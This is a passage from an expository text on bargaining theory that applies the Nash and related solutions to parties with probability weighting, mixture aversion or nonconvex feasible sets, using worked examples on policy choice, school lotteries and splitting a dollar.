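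| Agreement | Expected utility | With w(p) = p² | Nash product with w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| Policy B | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, 1) | 0.20 |
| Compromise C | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 70% chance of A, otherwise B | (0.76, 0.44) | (0.59, 0.27) | 0.16 |
| Even draw between A and B | (0.60, 0.60) | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.16 |

The value of the even draw falls from 0.60 to 0.40 for each party, so both now prefer the compromise, C. The first party prefers C to a draw when 0.2 + 0.8p² is less than 0.5, that is, when p is below about 0.61. By the same calculation, the second party prefers C when p is above about 0.39. Both therefore prefer C to any draw with p between these limits. Both can also do better than a more lopsided draw. For example, a 70% chance of A with B otherwise gives (0.59, 0.27), but a 45% chance of A with C otherwise gives (0.60, 0.29).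 C has a larger Nash product than any other lottery over the three policies.

Under expected utility, the draws between A and B form a straight line on which the two parties' utilities add up to 1.2. With probability weighting, the utilities add up to 0.4 + 0.8 × [w(p) + w(1 − p)]. The parties' chances of getting their favourite policy add up to 1, but the weights they give these chances may not. If the weights add up to less than 1, the curve of draws falls below the straight line, and mixing no longer makes the feasible set convex.

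The sag doesn't require mixture aversion. Two disappointment-averse parties with b = 1 are mixture-neutral, yet their weights for an even draw add up to 0.67. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, the weights add up to 0.84, and the even draw is still worth 0.54 to each party, so both prefer it to C. A lottery can therefore remain the best agreement even when the feasible set is not convex.

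For the pessimists with w(p) = p², the weighted-sum method never selects C, even though both parties prefer that agreement to the coin toss.

### The sag depends on the utility scale

Other numbers would also represent the same preferences over lotteries. For example, we can leave every value v up to 0.2 alone and replace every higher value by 0.2 + 0.8 × √((v − 0.2)/0.8). This preserves the ranking of lotteries. On the new scale A, B and disagreement keep their old values, and the draws between A and B lie on the straight line again, with the even draw at (0.60, 0.60). But C moves from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.69, 0.69), beyond the line.

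Both parties prefer C to the even draw on either scale, because this depends only on their preferences. The sag and the ranking by Nash product also depend on the choice of scale. If we went back to the original numbers and lowered only C, to (0.41, 0.41), both parties would still prefer C to the even draw at (0.40, 0.40), but C's Nash product would be 0.17, less than the 0.20 of A or B.

Expected-utility preferences have a natural utility scale, which is linear in the probabilities. The pessimists' preferences have no such scale, so the table above uses their utilities for definite outcomes and gives each lottery the value of an equally good definite outcome. In *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, a survey of solutions for nonconvex feasible sets, Xu and Yoshihara (2020) assume that each party has a utility scale on which differences are meaningful. The Nash product cannot be applied to nonconvex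 sets without an assumption of this kind.

### Separate lotteries for mixture-averse people

The distinct effects of mixture aversion are clearest when people receive separate goods. In *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences*, Dillenberger and Segal (2025) consider ten thousand children who need places at ten schools, each with a thousand places. Giving every child an equal chance of each school is ex ante Pareto efficient if all families have the same expected-utility preferences, but if the families are strictly mixture-averse, another method can always make some of them better off ex ante without making others worse off.

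The general model has several kinds of good, with the same number of units of each and one unit in total per person. An allocation gives each person a lottery over the goods, and people's chances of getting a particular good must add up to the number of units of that good. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that a single draw can then give every person exactly the promised chances. People may rank the goods differently and have different attitudes to risk, but all are strictly mixture-averse and prefer higher chances of better goods.

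The main theorem is that in an efficient allocation, for any three goods, at most one person has a chance of getting each of the three. Ten schools form 120 sets of three, so at most 120 of the ten thousand children can face more than two possible schools. Every other child gets either a definite school or a lottery between two.

The proof uses trades in probabilities. Suppose that three goods have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and that two people with w(p) = p² each have an equal chance of all three. Each lottery is worth 0.278. One person then gives the other her 1/3 chance of the middle good in exchange for a 2/9 chance of the best and a 1/9 chance of the worst. She ends up with a 5/9 chance of the best good and a 4/9 chance of the worst. He ends up with a 1/9 chance of the best, a 2/3 chance of the middle good and a 2/9 chance of the worst. Both lotteries are now worth 0.309, so both people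 gain. If they had maximised expected utility with the same utilities, any gain for one would have been a loss for the other.

Dillenberger and Segal show that a trade of this kind is available whenever two people each have some chance of the same three goods. If they rank two of the goods differently, they swap chances of those two. If they rank all three alike, we can draw each person's lottery as a point in a probability triangle. Along any line through a mixture-averse person's lottery, at least one direction leads to something better. If we choose a line whose slope is between those of the two indifference curves, one person gains by moving in one direction and the other gains by moving in the opposite direction. If they move by equal amounts, the total chances of each good stay the same.

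Expected-utility maximisers can also get lotteries over two goods. Dillenberger and Segal point out that much the same theorem holds for them when their attitudes to risk over the three goods differ. With mixture aversion, though, even identical people should get different lotteries.

This need not leave anyone worse off than anyone else, though it looks unfair. If everyone has the same preferences, there is always an efficient allocation in which all the lotteries are equally good. With ten schools, it uses at most 25 different two-school lotteries. If there are too few places and having no school is bad enough, almost every family faces a lottery between one particular school and no school, and the better the school, the lower the chance of getting in.

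Families might still suspect that officials know something about the schools and have given the better lotteries to their friends. A fair draw to decide who gets which lottery would remove the suspicion. But if people multiply out the probabilities of the two stages, this extra draw makes all of them worse off. In the example with two people, a coin toss to decide who takes which side of the trade returns both to an equal chance of each good, and the value falls from 0.309 to 0.278. The extra draw does not make people worse off if they instead satisfy compound independence, which means that replacing any lottery inside a larger one with an equally good lottery does not change the value of the whole. Dillenberger and Segal say that, to their knowledge, nobody has closely examined how people treat two-stage lotteries in this setting.

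No one has thoroughly tested whether people are mixture-averse about schools or similar goods. Dillenberger and Segal read Camerer and Ho's experiments as showing that people dislike mixtures for gains but like them for losses. Chew and Waller's small experiment suggested the opposite. The theorem is a strong result, but it is still uncertain whether many people have the preferences it assumes. To use it fully, an authority would also have to know people's preferences over lotteries, and people may have reason to misreport them.

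### Fair allocations when people like mixtures

The opposite assumption gives more familiar results. In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) study the same kind of problem with one unit of each good. They assume that preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity here means that if two lotteries are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. Mixture-loving and mixture-neutral people satisfy this condition. The results do not require independence, or even transitivity.

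They adapt a method that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979. Everyone gets an equal budget of artificial money and buys chances of the objects at common prices. With convex preferences, some set of prices always makes demand equal supply. The result is envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another person's lottery, because everyone could have afforded any of the others. It is also weakly efficient, meaning that no other assignment is better for everyone. If one were, each person's new lottery would cost more than the budget, since otherwise the person would have bought it. The new assignment would then cost more in total than the original, which is impossible because both distribute the same objects at the same prices.

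The market outcome can fall short of full efficiency. In one example with three people and three objects, the third person has intransitive preferences and finds an even chance of the second and third objects as good as any other lottery. The market can give her this lottery. She would have been just as content with the third object for certain, and the other two people would then have got better lotteries. For a broad class of preferences, Becker and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring each person to strictly prefer her best lotteries to all others. Everyone in this class whose preferences over the objects themselves are transitive meets the requirement.

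In such a market, a small change in prices may make a mixture-averse buyer switch from one two-good lottery to a quite different one. Because demand can jump in this way, there may be no prices at which it equals supply. Dillenberger and Segal avoid this problem by assuming a continuum of people. Identical buyers can then split among several equally good lotteries, so total demand changes smoothly, and the outcome is both efficient and envy-free. A negotiation between two parties lacks the large population that this solution requires.

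### What carries over to a shared policy

In the running example, both parties live under the same policy, so if the first party gets a higher chance of A, the second does too. They cannot trade chances or hold different lotteries that are equally good for both. The results on schools therefore do not apply directly.

A similar argument does limit how two strictly mixture-averse parties should randomise. If a lottery gives A, B and C each some chance, we can draw the line tangent to the first party's indifference curve at that point in the probability triangle. Moving either way along this line leads to lotteries the first party likes better, because the lotteries it likes no better than the original form a convex set on one side of the line. At least one direction is also better for the second party, so both should agree to move that way. The same reasoning applies to any three policies,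 so an efficient lottery between two such parties gives a chance to at most two policies, however many are on offer.

This distinguishes mixture-averse parties from other pessimists. A party with Gul's preferences is indifferent along its touching line, so the argument gives it no reason to move. The argument also fails when there are three parties, because the only direction that helps the second party may hurt the third.

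### Solutions for feasible sets that are not convex

Parties may face a non-convex feasible set even if they maximise expected utility, because they may be unable or unwilling to use a lottery. Qin, Shi and Tan (2015), in *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*, note that randomised agreements can cause conflict once the parties know the result, and that economists have considered them impractical for bargaining between employers and employees. In their example, two firms sell the same product and cannot pay each other directly. One firm has no production costs, the other has a cost of 10 per unit, and customers buy 20 − p units at price p. The low-cost firm could earn 100 on its own, and the high-cost firm 25. If the high-cost firm is to earn 12.5, the low-cost firm can earn only about 40, compared with 50 on the straight line between the two extremes. The difference arises because the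 high-cost firm has to produce to earn a profit, and it spends 10 per unit on goods that the other firm could make at no cost.

Nash's proof does not work for such sets. In the running example with pessimists, rescaling the utilities to put C at (1, 1) puts A at (2, 0.4). The proof requires the whole feasible set to lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and A is above it. C still has the largest Nash product, but we need a different argument for choosing it.

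Without C, only A, B and the draws between them remain, and even maximising the product does not pick a single outcome. A and B tie at 0.20, and every draw between them has a lower product, down to about 0.16 near the middle. The 50–50 draw is still efficient, because any other draw is worse for one party. The main solutions pick different outcomes in this version of the example.

#### Allowing more than one answer

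In 1980 Mamoru Kaneko proposed that the solution be the set of all agreements with the largest Nash product. In the version without C, this set consists of A and B. Kaneko derived the solution from axioms much like Nash's, plus a continuity condition that Xu and Yoshihara later found unnecessary.

The main change is to Nash's symmetry axiom, which combined two conditions that are equivalent in convex problems with a single solution. Anonymity requires that if a problem is unchanged when the parties trade places, the mirror image of any solution is also a solution. Equality requires that every solution to such a problem give the parties equal utilities. Kaneko's solution satisfies anonymity but not equality, since A gives one party five times the utility of the other.

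Xu and Yoshihara sketch a proof that does not use convexity. Any two agreements with the same Nash product become mirror images after a suitable change of units. For example, (3, 12) and (9, 4) both have a product of 36, and multiplying the second party's utilities by ¾ turns them into (3, 9) and (9, 3). If these are the only efficient agreements, both must be solutions by anonymity, and so by invariance both original agreements are solutions too. If we then lower one agreement slightly, the feasible set shrinks but still contains the other, which is now the only solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agreement with a higher product is therefore always chosen over one with a lower product.

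The solution still leaves the parties to choose between A and B. Tossing a coin is the natural method, but each party values the toss at 0.40, so its Nash product is lower than that of either policy. Using it to settle the tie would therefore mean agreeing to a lottery that the solution excludes.

#### Insisting on a single answer

The alternative is to require a rule that always picks one agreement. Cheng-Zhong Qin, Guofu Tan and Adam Wong report that Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, proved that any such rule must maximise a weighted Nash product if it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and invariance and gives both parties more than disagreement. The product is u₁^α × u₂^(1−α), where α is the first party's bargaining power and disagreement gives both parties zero utility. The axioms do not determine which point is chosen if several tie.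 With equal bargaining power, such a rule must pick either A or B in the version without C, and so favour one party in a symmetric problem. Qin and colleagues have since characterised a rule that explicitly favours one party by always breaking ties its way.

Qin and colleagues identify exactly when ties cannot occur. They take the logarithm of each party's gain over disagreement, which turns the weighted product into a weighted sum. If the frontier of the resulting set is strictly concave, the weighted sum has only one maximum at each level of bargaining power, and the three axioms determine the solution once we fix that level. They call such problems log-convex and prove that uniqueness fails for any larger class. The condition is weaker than convexity, and the example with two firms satisfies it.

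The running example does not satisfy it, even with C. With equal bargaining power, the solution is C. If the first party's bargaining power rises to about 0.57, A and C tie, and beyond that the solution jumps to A, which reduces the second party's utility from 0.5 to 0.2. Under expected utility, the same change would only raise the chance of A in the draw from 50% to about 60%. A small disagreement about bargaining power can therefore matter much more when the parties dislike draws.

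#### Keeping equality but giving up some efficiency

Conley and Wilkie (1996), in *An Extension of the Nash Bargaining Solution to Nonconvex Problems*, proposed a rule that always gives one answer and treats the parties symmetrically. It first enlarges the feasible set to what it would be if the parties valued draws linearly, and finds the Nash solution of the enlarged set. It then selects the best feasible agreement on the line from that solution to the disagreement point. In the running example, the Nash solution of the enlarged set is (0.6, 0.6) and the disagreement point is (0, 0), so the rule selects C at (0.5, 0.5), or the even draw at (0.4, 0.4) if C is unavailable.

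The rule satisfies only weak efficiency, and it replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition on how the solution changes when the feasible set grows. Suppose the parties can choose only A or B, with no draws, but can always throw away utility. The rule then gives (0.2, 0.2). No available agreement would make both parties better off, but A would give the first party 1 without making the second worse off. Real parties would probably not turn down such an improvement, although they might disagree about who should get it. A further objection for pessimists is that the rule sets the ratio of their gains by reference to a draw worth (0.6, 0.6), although no draw is worth that to them.

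The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same answers in these examples. *The bargaining problem without convexity* (Conley and Wilkie 1991) shows that the characterisation of this solution remains valid without convexity if the parties can throw away utility and we require only weak efficiency. If they cannot throw away utility and the feasible set contains only a few separate points, there may be no agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

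#### Relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives

Some recent work keeps a weaker form of Nash's most disputed axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, requires the solution to stay the same when the feasible set shrinks but still contains it, only if the parties' largest possible utilities are equal to each other before and after. This answers the complaint that removing one party's best options may weaken its position, because the condition does not apply if only that party's largest possible utility falls. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy the condition. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives the relative utilitarian solution using a similar condition, which applies only if each party's largest possible utility stays the same.

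With the other standard axioms and continuity, Nakamura obtains a family of solutions with Nash's at one extreme and Kalai and Smorodinsky's at the other. Each solution divides each party's utility by the largest utility that party could get, then scores agreements by weighted products of the results. The weights may differ from one agreement to another. Nakamura describes an arbitrator who consults several experts, all of whom dislike inequality and score agreements accordingly. The arbitrator gives each agreement the highest score it received from any expert.

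Suppose a single expert lets each party's weight vary between 1 − t and t, and scores each agreement using the weights that give it the lowest score. Policy A scores 0.2 to the power t, and the even draw scores 0.4 whatever the weights. If t is ½, the weights are always equal, A scores 0.45 and the result matches Nash's. If t is 1, A scores 0.2 and the expert chooses the even draw, which is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky result. The expert switches from A to the draw at about t = 0.57, so a modest concern for the worse-off party is enough to favour the draw.

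Xu and Yoshihara also require independence only when each party's largest possible utility stays the same, and they break ties in favour of equality. Among the agreements with the largest Nash product, their equitable Nash solution picks the one at which the worse-off party gets the largest fraction of its best possible utility. For example, (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4) all have a product of 36. The smaller fraction is 1/2 at (6, 6) and 1/3 at the other two, so the solution is (6, 6). This works well when one of the tied agreements is a compromise, but it cannot choose between A and B, where the worse-off party gets 0.2 either way.

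Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, question a different part of the axiom. When a solution may contain several agreements, independence of irrelevant alternatives also implies that if two agreements are both chosen from a smaller set, the solution to a larger set must contain both or neither. They consider an equal outcome and an unequal outcome with a higher total, both chosen because neither is clearly better. If a new outcome improves on the equal one for everybody, it seems sensible to drop the equal outcome and keep the unequal one. The axiom forbids this, so they weaken it.

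Their solutions can select more agreements than Nash's does. One type uses weighted Nash products for a range of bargaining powers, and rejects an agreement only if some other agreement has a higher product at every bargaining power in the range. In the running example with C, a range from 0.45 to 0.55 leaves only C. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 also leaves A and B, since each has a higher product than C when the party it favours has a bargaining power of 0.6. With the wider range, the parties don't need a precise judgement about bargaining power, but they must choose among all three policies by some other means.

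## The Nash solution restated in terms of preferences

Most rules for nonconvex feasible sets multiply the parties' utilities, and for parties who do not maximise expected utility, the result can depend on the choice of scale. Even on Nash's own scale, the product is hard to interpret. In the running example, expected-utility parties value the even draw at 0.6 each, because each finds it as good as a 60% chance of its favourite policy. The product of these values, 0.36, does not describe either party's choices, and a negotiator would struggle to explain to either of them why the product should be as large as possible.

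Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, define the solution without using utility numbers. They describe agreements in physical terms and start from each party's preferences over lotteries whose prizes are agreements or disagreement. The ordinal Nash solution is an agreement that each party can defend against any demand the other makes. It coincides with Nash's solution when both parties maximise expected utility, but its definition also makes sense when they don't.

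### Objections and counter-objections

Suppose agreement y has been proposed and the first party prefers x. It can press for x by issuing an ultimatum or walking out for a week, but this may end the talks. Let px be the lottery that gives x with probability p and disagreement otherwise. The first party has a credible objection to y if it prefers px to y, because pressing for x is then worth the risk. The second party has a counter-objection if it finds py at least as good as x, because it is then willing to hold out for y at the same risk.

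An agreement y is an ordinal Nash solution if, for every agreement x and every probability p:

- whenever the first party prefers px to y, the second finds py at least as good as x;
- whenever the second party prefers px to y, the first finds py at least as good as x.

Each condition uses only one party's preferences, so nobody has to compare the parties' utilities. Only the probability of breakdown, 1 − p, links the two parties' positions. As a simplification, the definition uses the same probability for the party making the demand and the party resisting it.

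### Why this gives the Nash product under expected utility

If we set both parties' utility from disagreement at 0, an expected-utility party values px at p·u(x). An agreement that leaves one party with nothing cannot be a solution, because that party would accept almost any risk to get something better, and the other would not accept the same risk to prevent the change. So we can assume that y gives both parties more than 0.

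1. Suppose that y has the largest Nash product and that the first party objects with x and p, so that p·u₁(x) > u₁(y).
2. Multiplying both sides by u₂(y) gives p·u₁(x)·u₂(y) > u₁(y)·u₂(y). The right-hand side is at least u₁(x)·u₂(x), because y has the largest product.
3. Dividing by u₁(x) gives p·u₂(y) > u₂(x), so the second party has a counter-objection. The same argument works for the second party's objections.
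4. Now suppose that some x has a larger product than y. At least one party must prefer x to y. If it is the first, then u₁(y)/u₁(x) is below 1, and it is also below u₂(x)/u₂(y).
5. We can choose a p above u₁(y)/u₁(x) but below both 1 and u₂(x)/u₂(y). The first party then prefers px to y, while the second prefers x to py and has no counter-objection. So y is not a solution.

The ratios in the proof measure how much risk each party will take. The first party will accept a probability of breakdown of up to 1 − u₁(y)/u₁(x) to replace y with x, and the second will accept up to 1 − u₂(x)/u₂(y) to keep y. The party that will take the larger risk supports the agreement with the larger Nash product. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had already based a theory of bargaining on such a comparison, and John Harsanyi pointed out in 1956 that the two theories were equivalent.

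### Objections to the compromise

We can now test policy C without multiplying anything. If the first party demands A, it gives up a utility of 0.5 for a chance at a utility of 1. If the second party gives in, its utility falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

| Both parties' preferences | First party prefers a chance p of A to C if | Second party holds out for C if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p > 0.50 | p ≥ 0.40 |
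| Rank-dependent utility, w(p) = p² | p > 0.71 | p ≥ 0.63 |
| Disappointment aversion, b = 1 | p > 0.67 | p ≥ 0.57 |

In every row, the second party can answer any credible objection. By symmetry, the first party can answer any demand for B, so C is a solution when the parties can choose only among the three definite policies. Probability weighting makes both parties more cautious, but when they share a weighting function, it does not change which of them will take the larger risk.

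The result changes if only the first party is a pessimist with w(p) = p² and the second maximises expected utility. The second party demands B whenever its chance of getting it is above 50%. The first party holds out for C only if the chance of avoiding breakdown is at least 63%. So if the second party presses for B with a 45% risk of breakdown, the first party prefers to give in. C is no longer a solution, and B is the only policy of the three that survives every objection.

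If the parties can also propose lotteries over the policies, expected-utility parties abandon C for the even draw, which both prefer to C without any threat. Two pessimists with w(p) = p² stay with C. If they multiply the probabilities when they face a chance of a lottery, each values a chance p of any lottery at p² times the value of that lottery. The test therefore selects the option with the largest Nash product of their utilities, which is C.

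The test also determines which utility scale to use. When we lowered C to (0.41, 0.41) for the two pessimists, its Nash product fell below that of A, but on the alternative scale C would still have the larger product, 0.37 against 0.20. The first party prefers a 67% chance of A to this weaker C, and the second prefers A to a 67% chance of C. These objections do not depend on the scale, so the weaker C is not a solution.

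### The axioms and the preferences they cover

Rubinstein and colleagues derive their solution from revised versions of efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They don't need an invariance axiom, because the theory contains no utility numbers to rescale. Efficiency keeps its usual meaning. A problem is symmetric if some relabelling of the agreements swaps the parties' preferences, and the solution must then be an agreement that the relabelling leaves unchanged.

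The new version of independence keeps the set of agreements fixed and varies the preferences. If one party becomes more reluctant to take risks for agreements it likes better than the solution, while its attitude to worse agreements stays the same, the solution should not change. This party now has fewer credible objections, and it can answer the other party's objections as before. The usual complaint against Nash's axiom is that removing one party's best options weakens its position. This does not apply directly here, since no options disappear, but a party that has become more timid about asking for more has arguably lost bargaining strength too, and the new axiom does not take this into account.

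In *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018) list the conditions that the theory places on the problem. Preferences are continuous, and the set of agreements is closed and bounded. No agreement is worse than disagreement for either party, and at least one is better for both. No two agreements are equivalent for both parties. Each party has a single favourite agreement, which is worth no more to the other party than disagreement. The most demanding condition is that for any lottery between two agreements, there is a definite agreement that both parties find as good as the lottery. The running example violates the last two conditions. We can still apply the definition to it, but we cannot assume that a solution exists or is unique.

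The theory also restricts preferences over lotteries. One restriction, homogeneity, requires at least that a party indifferent between x and a chance q of its favourite agreement is also indifferent between a chance p of x and a chance pq of that favourite. If the party weights probabilities by a function w, this means w(pq) = w(p)·w(q). Power functions such as p² satisfy this equation, but disappointment aversion with b = 1 does not, because w(0.5)² is about 0.11 and w(0.25) is about 0.14.

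The paper soon drew responses, among them a comment by Mariotti (1993), *On "On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution"*. Grant and Kajii (1995) argued in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory* that the restrictions exclude essentially all the rank-dependent and mixture-neutral preferences that can explain choices like Allais's. Economists had developed these theories to explain such choices, so the extension beyond expected utility covered much less than it seemed to.

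Grant and Kajii showed that the analysis still works for a wider class of preferences, including some rank-dependent ones. Parties with these preferences have what Grant and Kajii call a disagreement linear representation, a utility scale that is linear in probability for lotteries between an agreement and disagreement, though not necessarily for other lotteries. For pessimists with w(p) = p², this scale is the square root of their original utilities. C is then worth 0.71 to each party, and A is worth 1 to the first and 0.45 to the second. The Nash products are 0.50 for C and 0.45 for A, so C is again the solution.

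Bastianello and LiCalzi later weakened the conditions further. For each party, they measure an agreement by the chance of getting the party's favourite that the party finds equally good. If preferences are homogeneous and each party prefers a higher chance of any agreement to a lower one, every agreement with the largest product of these chances is an ordinal Nash solution. The proof is almost the same as for expected utility and doesn't require a convex problem. Without convexity there may be several solutions. For example, if C is unavailable to the two pessimists, A and B both survive all objections, which agrees with Kaneko's solution, but the even draw between A and B doesn't survive.

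Hanany and Safra (2000), in *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist and be unique. They identified a large family of preferences that guarantees a solution when both parties' preferences belong to it. For any party whose preferences lie outside the family, there is some opponent inside it with whom that party has no solution.

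### A formula for parties who weight probabilities

In *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996) wanted a version of the solution that applied economists could use as easily as the Nash product. In their model, two parties divide a dollar and get nothing if they disagree. Each party i values a chance p of a share xᵢ at wᵢ(p)·uᵢ(xᵢ), where uᵢ(0) = 0. This form covers both rank-dependent utility and disappointment aversion.

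Suppose the parties are about to agree on some division and the first party demands a small additional share ε. If it gets the share, its utility rises by a fraction of about ε·u₁′/u₁, where u₁′ is the slope of its utility function at the proposed division. A small risk r of breakdown lowers the decision weight from 1 to about 1 − r·w₁′(1), where w₁′(1) is the slope of the weighting function at certainty. The objection is therefore credible if

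r < ε · u₁′ / (u₁ · w₁′(1)).

The second party would lose a fraction of about ε·u₂′/u₂ of its utility by giving in. It will hold out at any risk up to

ε · u₂′ / (u₂ · w₂′(1)).

To answer all such demands, the second party's limit must be at least as high as the first party's. When the second party makes the demand, the first party's limit must be at least as high as the second's. Both requirements hold only if the limits are equal:

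w₂′(1) · u₁′/u₁ = w₁′(1) · u₂′/u₂.

This is the condition for maximising w₂′(1)·ln u₁ + w₁′(1)·ln u₂, or equivalently the product

u₁^(w₂′(1)) · u₂^(w₁′(1)).

Houba and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each utility function is concave, so the condition identifies a maximum.

Only the slopes at certainty appear in the formula, because a party that wants one more cent will risk only a tiny probability of losing everything, so its weighting of a 50% chance is irrelevant. For example, w(p) = p² and disappointment aversion with b = 1 give an even chance different weights, but both functions have a slope of 2 at certainty. Two parties with these weighting functions and linear utilities therefore split the dollar equally.

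Each party's exponent is the slope of the other party's weighting function, so a party that is more sensitive to a small risk gets less. The formula has the same form as the weighted Nash product with bargaining power α = w₂′(1) / (w₁′(1) + w₂′(1)). Someone who saw only the final division could not tell whether the party with less had little bargaining power or a strong dislike of small risks. The slope at certainty may be very large in practice, to judge by the discounts people wanted for insurance that might not pay.

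The theorem only describes what a solution must look like if one exists. Houba and colleagues rely on Rubinstein and colleagues' existence result, but many of the preferences they consider are outside the class Rubinstein and colleagues covered. The formula covers only small demands, so we still have to check that larger ones fail.

Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function becomes infinitely steep as p approaches 1, so the formula does not apply to it. If the parties have such functions with different values of γ, every division of the dollar is open to an objection. As a demand gets smaller, the risk that the party with the lower γ is willing to take shrinks faster than the risk the other is willing to take. So at any division that gives both parties something, the party with the higher γ can find a small demand that the other will not resist. If one party gets everything, the party left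 with nothing has an objection.

### Splitting a dollar

Suppose both parties have linear utility, but the first has disappointment aversion b = 1 and the second maximises expected utility. The slopes at certainty are 2 and 1, so the solution maximises x₁ · x₂². The first party gets 1/3 of the dollar and the second gets 2/3.

An equal split fails in the following case. Suppose the second party demands 60 cents at a 15% risk of breakdown. An 85% chance of 60 cents is worth 51 cents to the second party, which is more than the 50 it has. The first party gives an 85% chance a weight of 0.74, so it values holding out for 50 cents at 37 cents and prefers to take the remaining 40.

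At 1/3, larger demands also fail. If the first party demands a share x, it has a credible objection only when p is above 2/(1 + 3x). The second party holds out whenever p is at least 3(1 − x)/2, which never exceeds 2/(1 + 3x). For example, the first party will demand half the dollar only if p is above 0.80, and the second will resist that demand if p is at least 0.75. A similar calculation rules out demands by the second party.

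Rubinstein and colleagues also restated the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution without utilities. It is the division at which each party is indifferent between their share and a chance p of getting the whole dollar, where p is the same for both. In this example, the first party's share is y = p/(2 − p), and the second party's share is 1 − y = p. Substituting p = 1 − y into the first equation gives y² + 2y − 1 = 0, so y = √2 − 1. The first party gets about 41 cents, and p is about 59%.

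The first party does better here than under the Nash version because the comparison depends on its attitude to a 59% chance, to which it gives a decision weight about 29% below the probability. In a dispute over a small amount, each percentage point of risk lowers the value it places on a lottery by twice as much as it would for an expected-utility party. The choice between the two solutions therefore matters even when the parties are dividing the same dollar and have the same utility function.

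### Alternating offers

Houba and colleagues doubted that the link between alternating offers and the Nash solution would extend to parties who weight probabilities, because such parties may change their minds during the talks.

Suppose that talks continue after each rejection with probability 0.9 and that a party has linear utility and disappointment aversion b = 1. Before the talks start, the party compares 82.5 cents after one rejection with a dollar after two. The probabilities of reaching these payoffs are 0.9 and 0.81, which disappointment aversion reduces to weights of 0.818 and 0.681. The options are therefore worth 67.5 and 68.1 cents, so the party plans to wait for the dollar. If the talks continue after the first rejection, the party chooses between 82.5 cents for certain and a 90% chance of a dollar. The chance of a dollar is now worth only 81.8 cents, so the party accepts the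 82.5 cents it had planned to refuse.

To rule out such reversals, we need the homogeneity condition, w(pq) = w(p)·w(q), to hold for the probabilities that come up in the talks. Without it, the parties do not face the same problem in every round, and Houba and colleagues note that one can generally write down how each round's proposals depend on the next round's but cannot solve the equations.

In *Bargaining and Boldness*, Burgos, Grant and Kajii (2002) study a game in which several parties take turns making offers and a rejection may end the talks. They define a party's marginal boldness as its willingness to risk disagreement for a marginal improvement in its position. If preferences are smooth, then as the risk of breakdown vanishes, the outcome approaches one at which all parties have equal marginal boldness. Any ordinal Nash solution also has this property.

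With decision weights, marginal boldness corresponds to u′/(u·w′(1)), the quantity we set equal for the two parties when deriving the formula. In the dollar example, it is 1/(1/3 × 2) = 1.5 for the first party and 1/(2/3 × 1) = 1.5 for the second. Burgos and colleagues thus resolve part of the doubt about alternating offers, but only for smooth preferences and very small risks. The outcome may differ if each rejection carries a 10% risk of collapse.

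### Lotteries as threats and lotteries as agreements

Lotteries serve here as threats. The parties consider what would happen if talks might break down, but they normally agree on a definite outcome. They can do so because the convexity condition guarantees that, for any lottery they might sign, some definite agreement is as good. The condition is often reasonable when the parties are bargaining over a divisible dollar, but it fails for expected-utility parties in the running example, where no single policy is as good for them as the even draw.

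The ordinal solution can assess a lottery as a possible agreement only if we add it to the set of agreements. A threat to hold out for the lottery then becomes a two-stage lottery, so we have to know how the parties evaluate such lotteries. A party might also accept some risk of failed negotiations as a normal part of bargaining but refuse to decide its policy by a coin toss. The definition allows such preferences, but a weighting function estimated from one kind of risk would not reveal them.

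Using lotteries as agreements can change the division even when the final agreement is certain. Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001), in *The Time-Preference Nash Solution*, consider two parties who follow Yaari's dual theory, with weighting functions p^α₁ and p^α₂, and who may agree on any lottery over divisions of a dollar. If α₁ = 4 and α₂ = 2, the objection test gives the first party 1/3, because that party is more sensitive to the threat of breakdown. Nash's product can instead be applied to the set of all pairs of values that lotteries give the parties. Both parties are pessimists, so a lottery never raises the sum of their values above one dollar. The set is therefore a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Nash solution is an equal split.

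The two methods always give the same outcome when the parties maximise expected utility. Otherwise, we have to decide whether attitudes to risk should affect the outcome through the threat of breakdown or only through the value of the agreement.

Dagan and colleagues interpret the second method separately, replacing the risk of breakdown with delay. A party objects to an agreement if it would rather wait for another one, and the opponent has a counter-objection if it would rather wait just as long for the original agreement than accept the new one now. The parties discount the future at the same rate, so a delay reduces both their values by the same factor, and the solution maximises the ordinary product of those values.

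One of the axioms says that the recommendation should stay the same if the parties know that the recommended agreement will take effect from a certain date unless they reach agreement by then. The approach needs no special assumptions about preferences over lotteries, so it can handle lotteries as agreements more easily than the original version.

The type of threat also affects which policy the parties choose when only the first party is a pessimist with w(p) = p². If they can choose only A, B or C, threats of breakdown lead to B. Threats of delay lead to C, because waiting is no worse for a pessimist than for anyone else. Negotiators who can easily resume talks after a rejection are closer to the case of delay.

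### The chance that both parties accept

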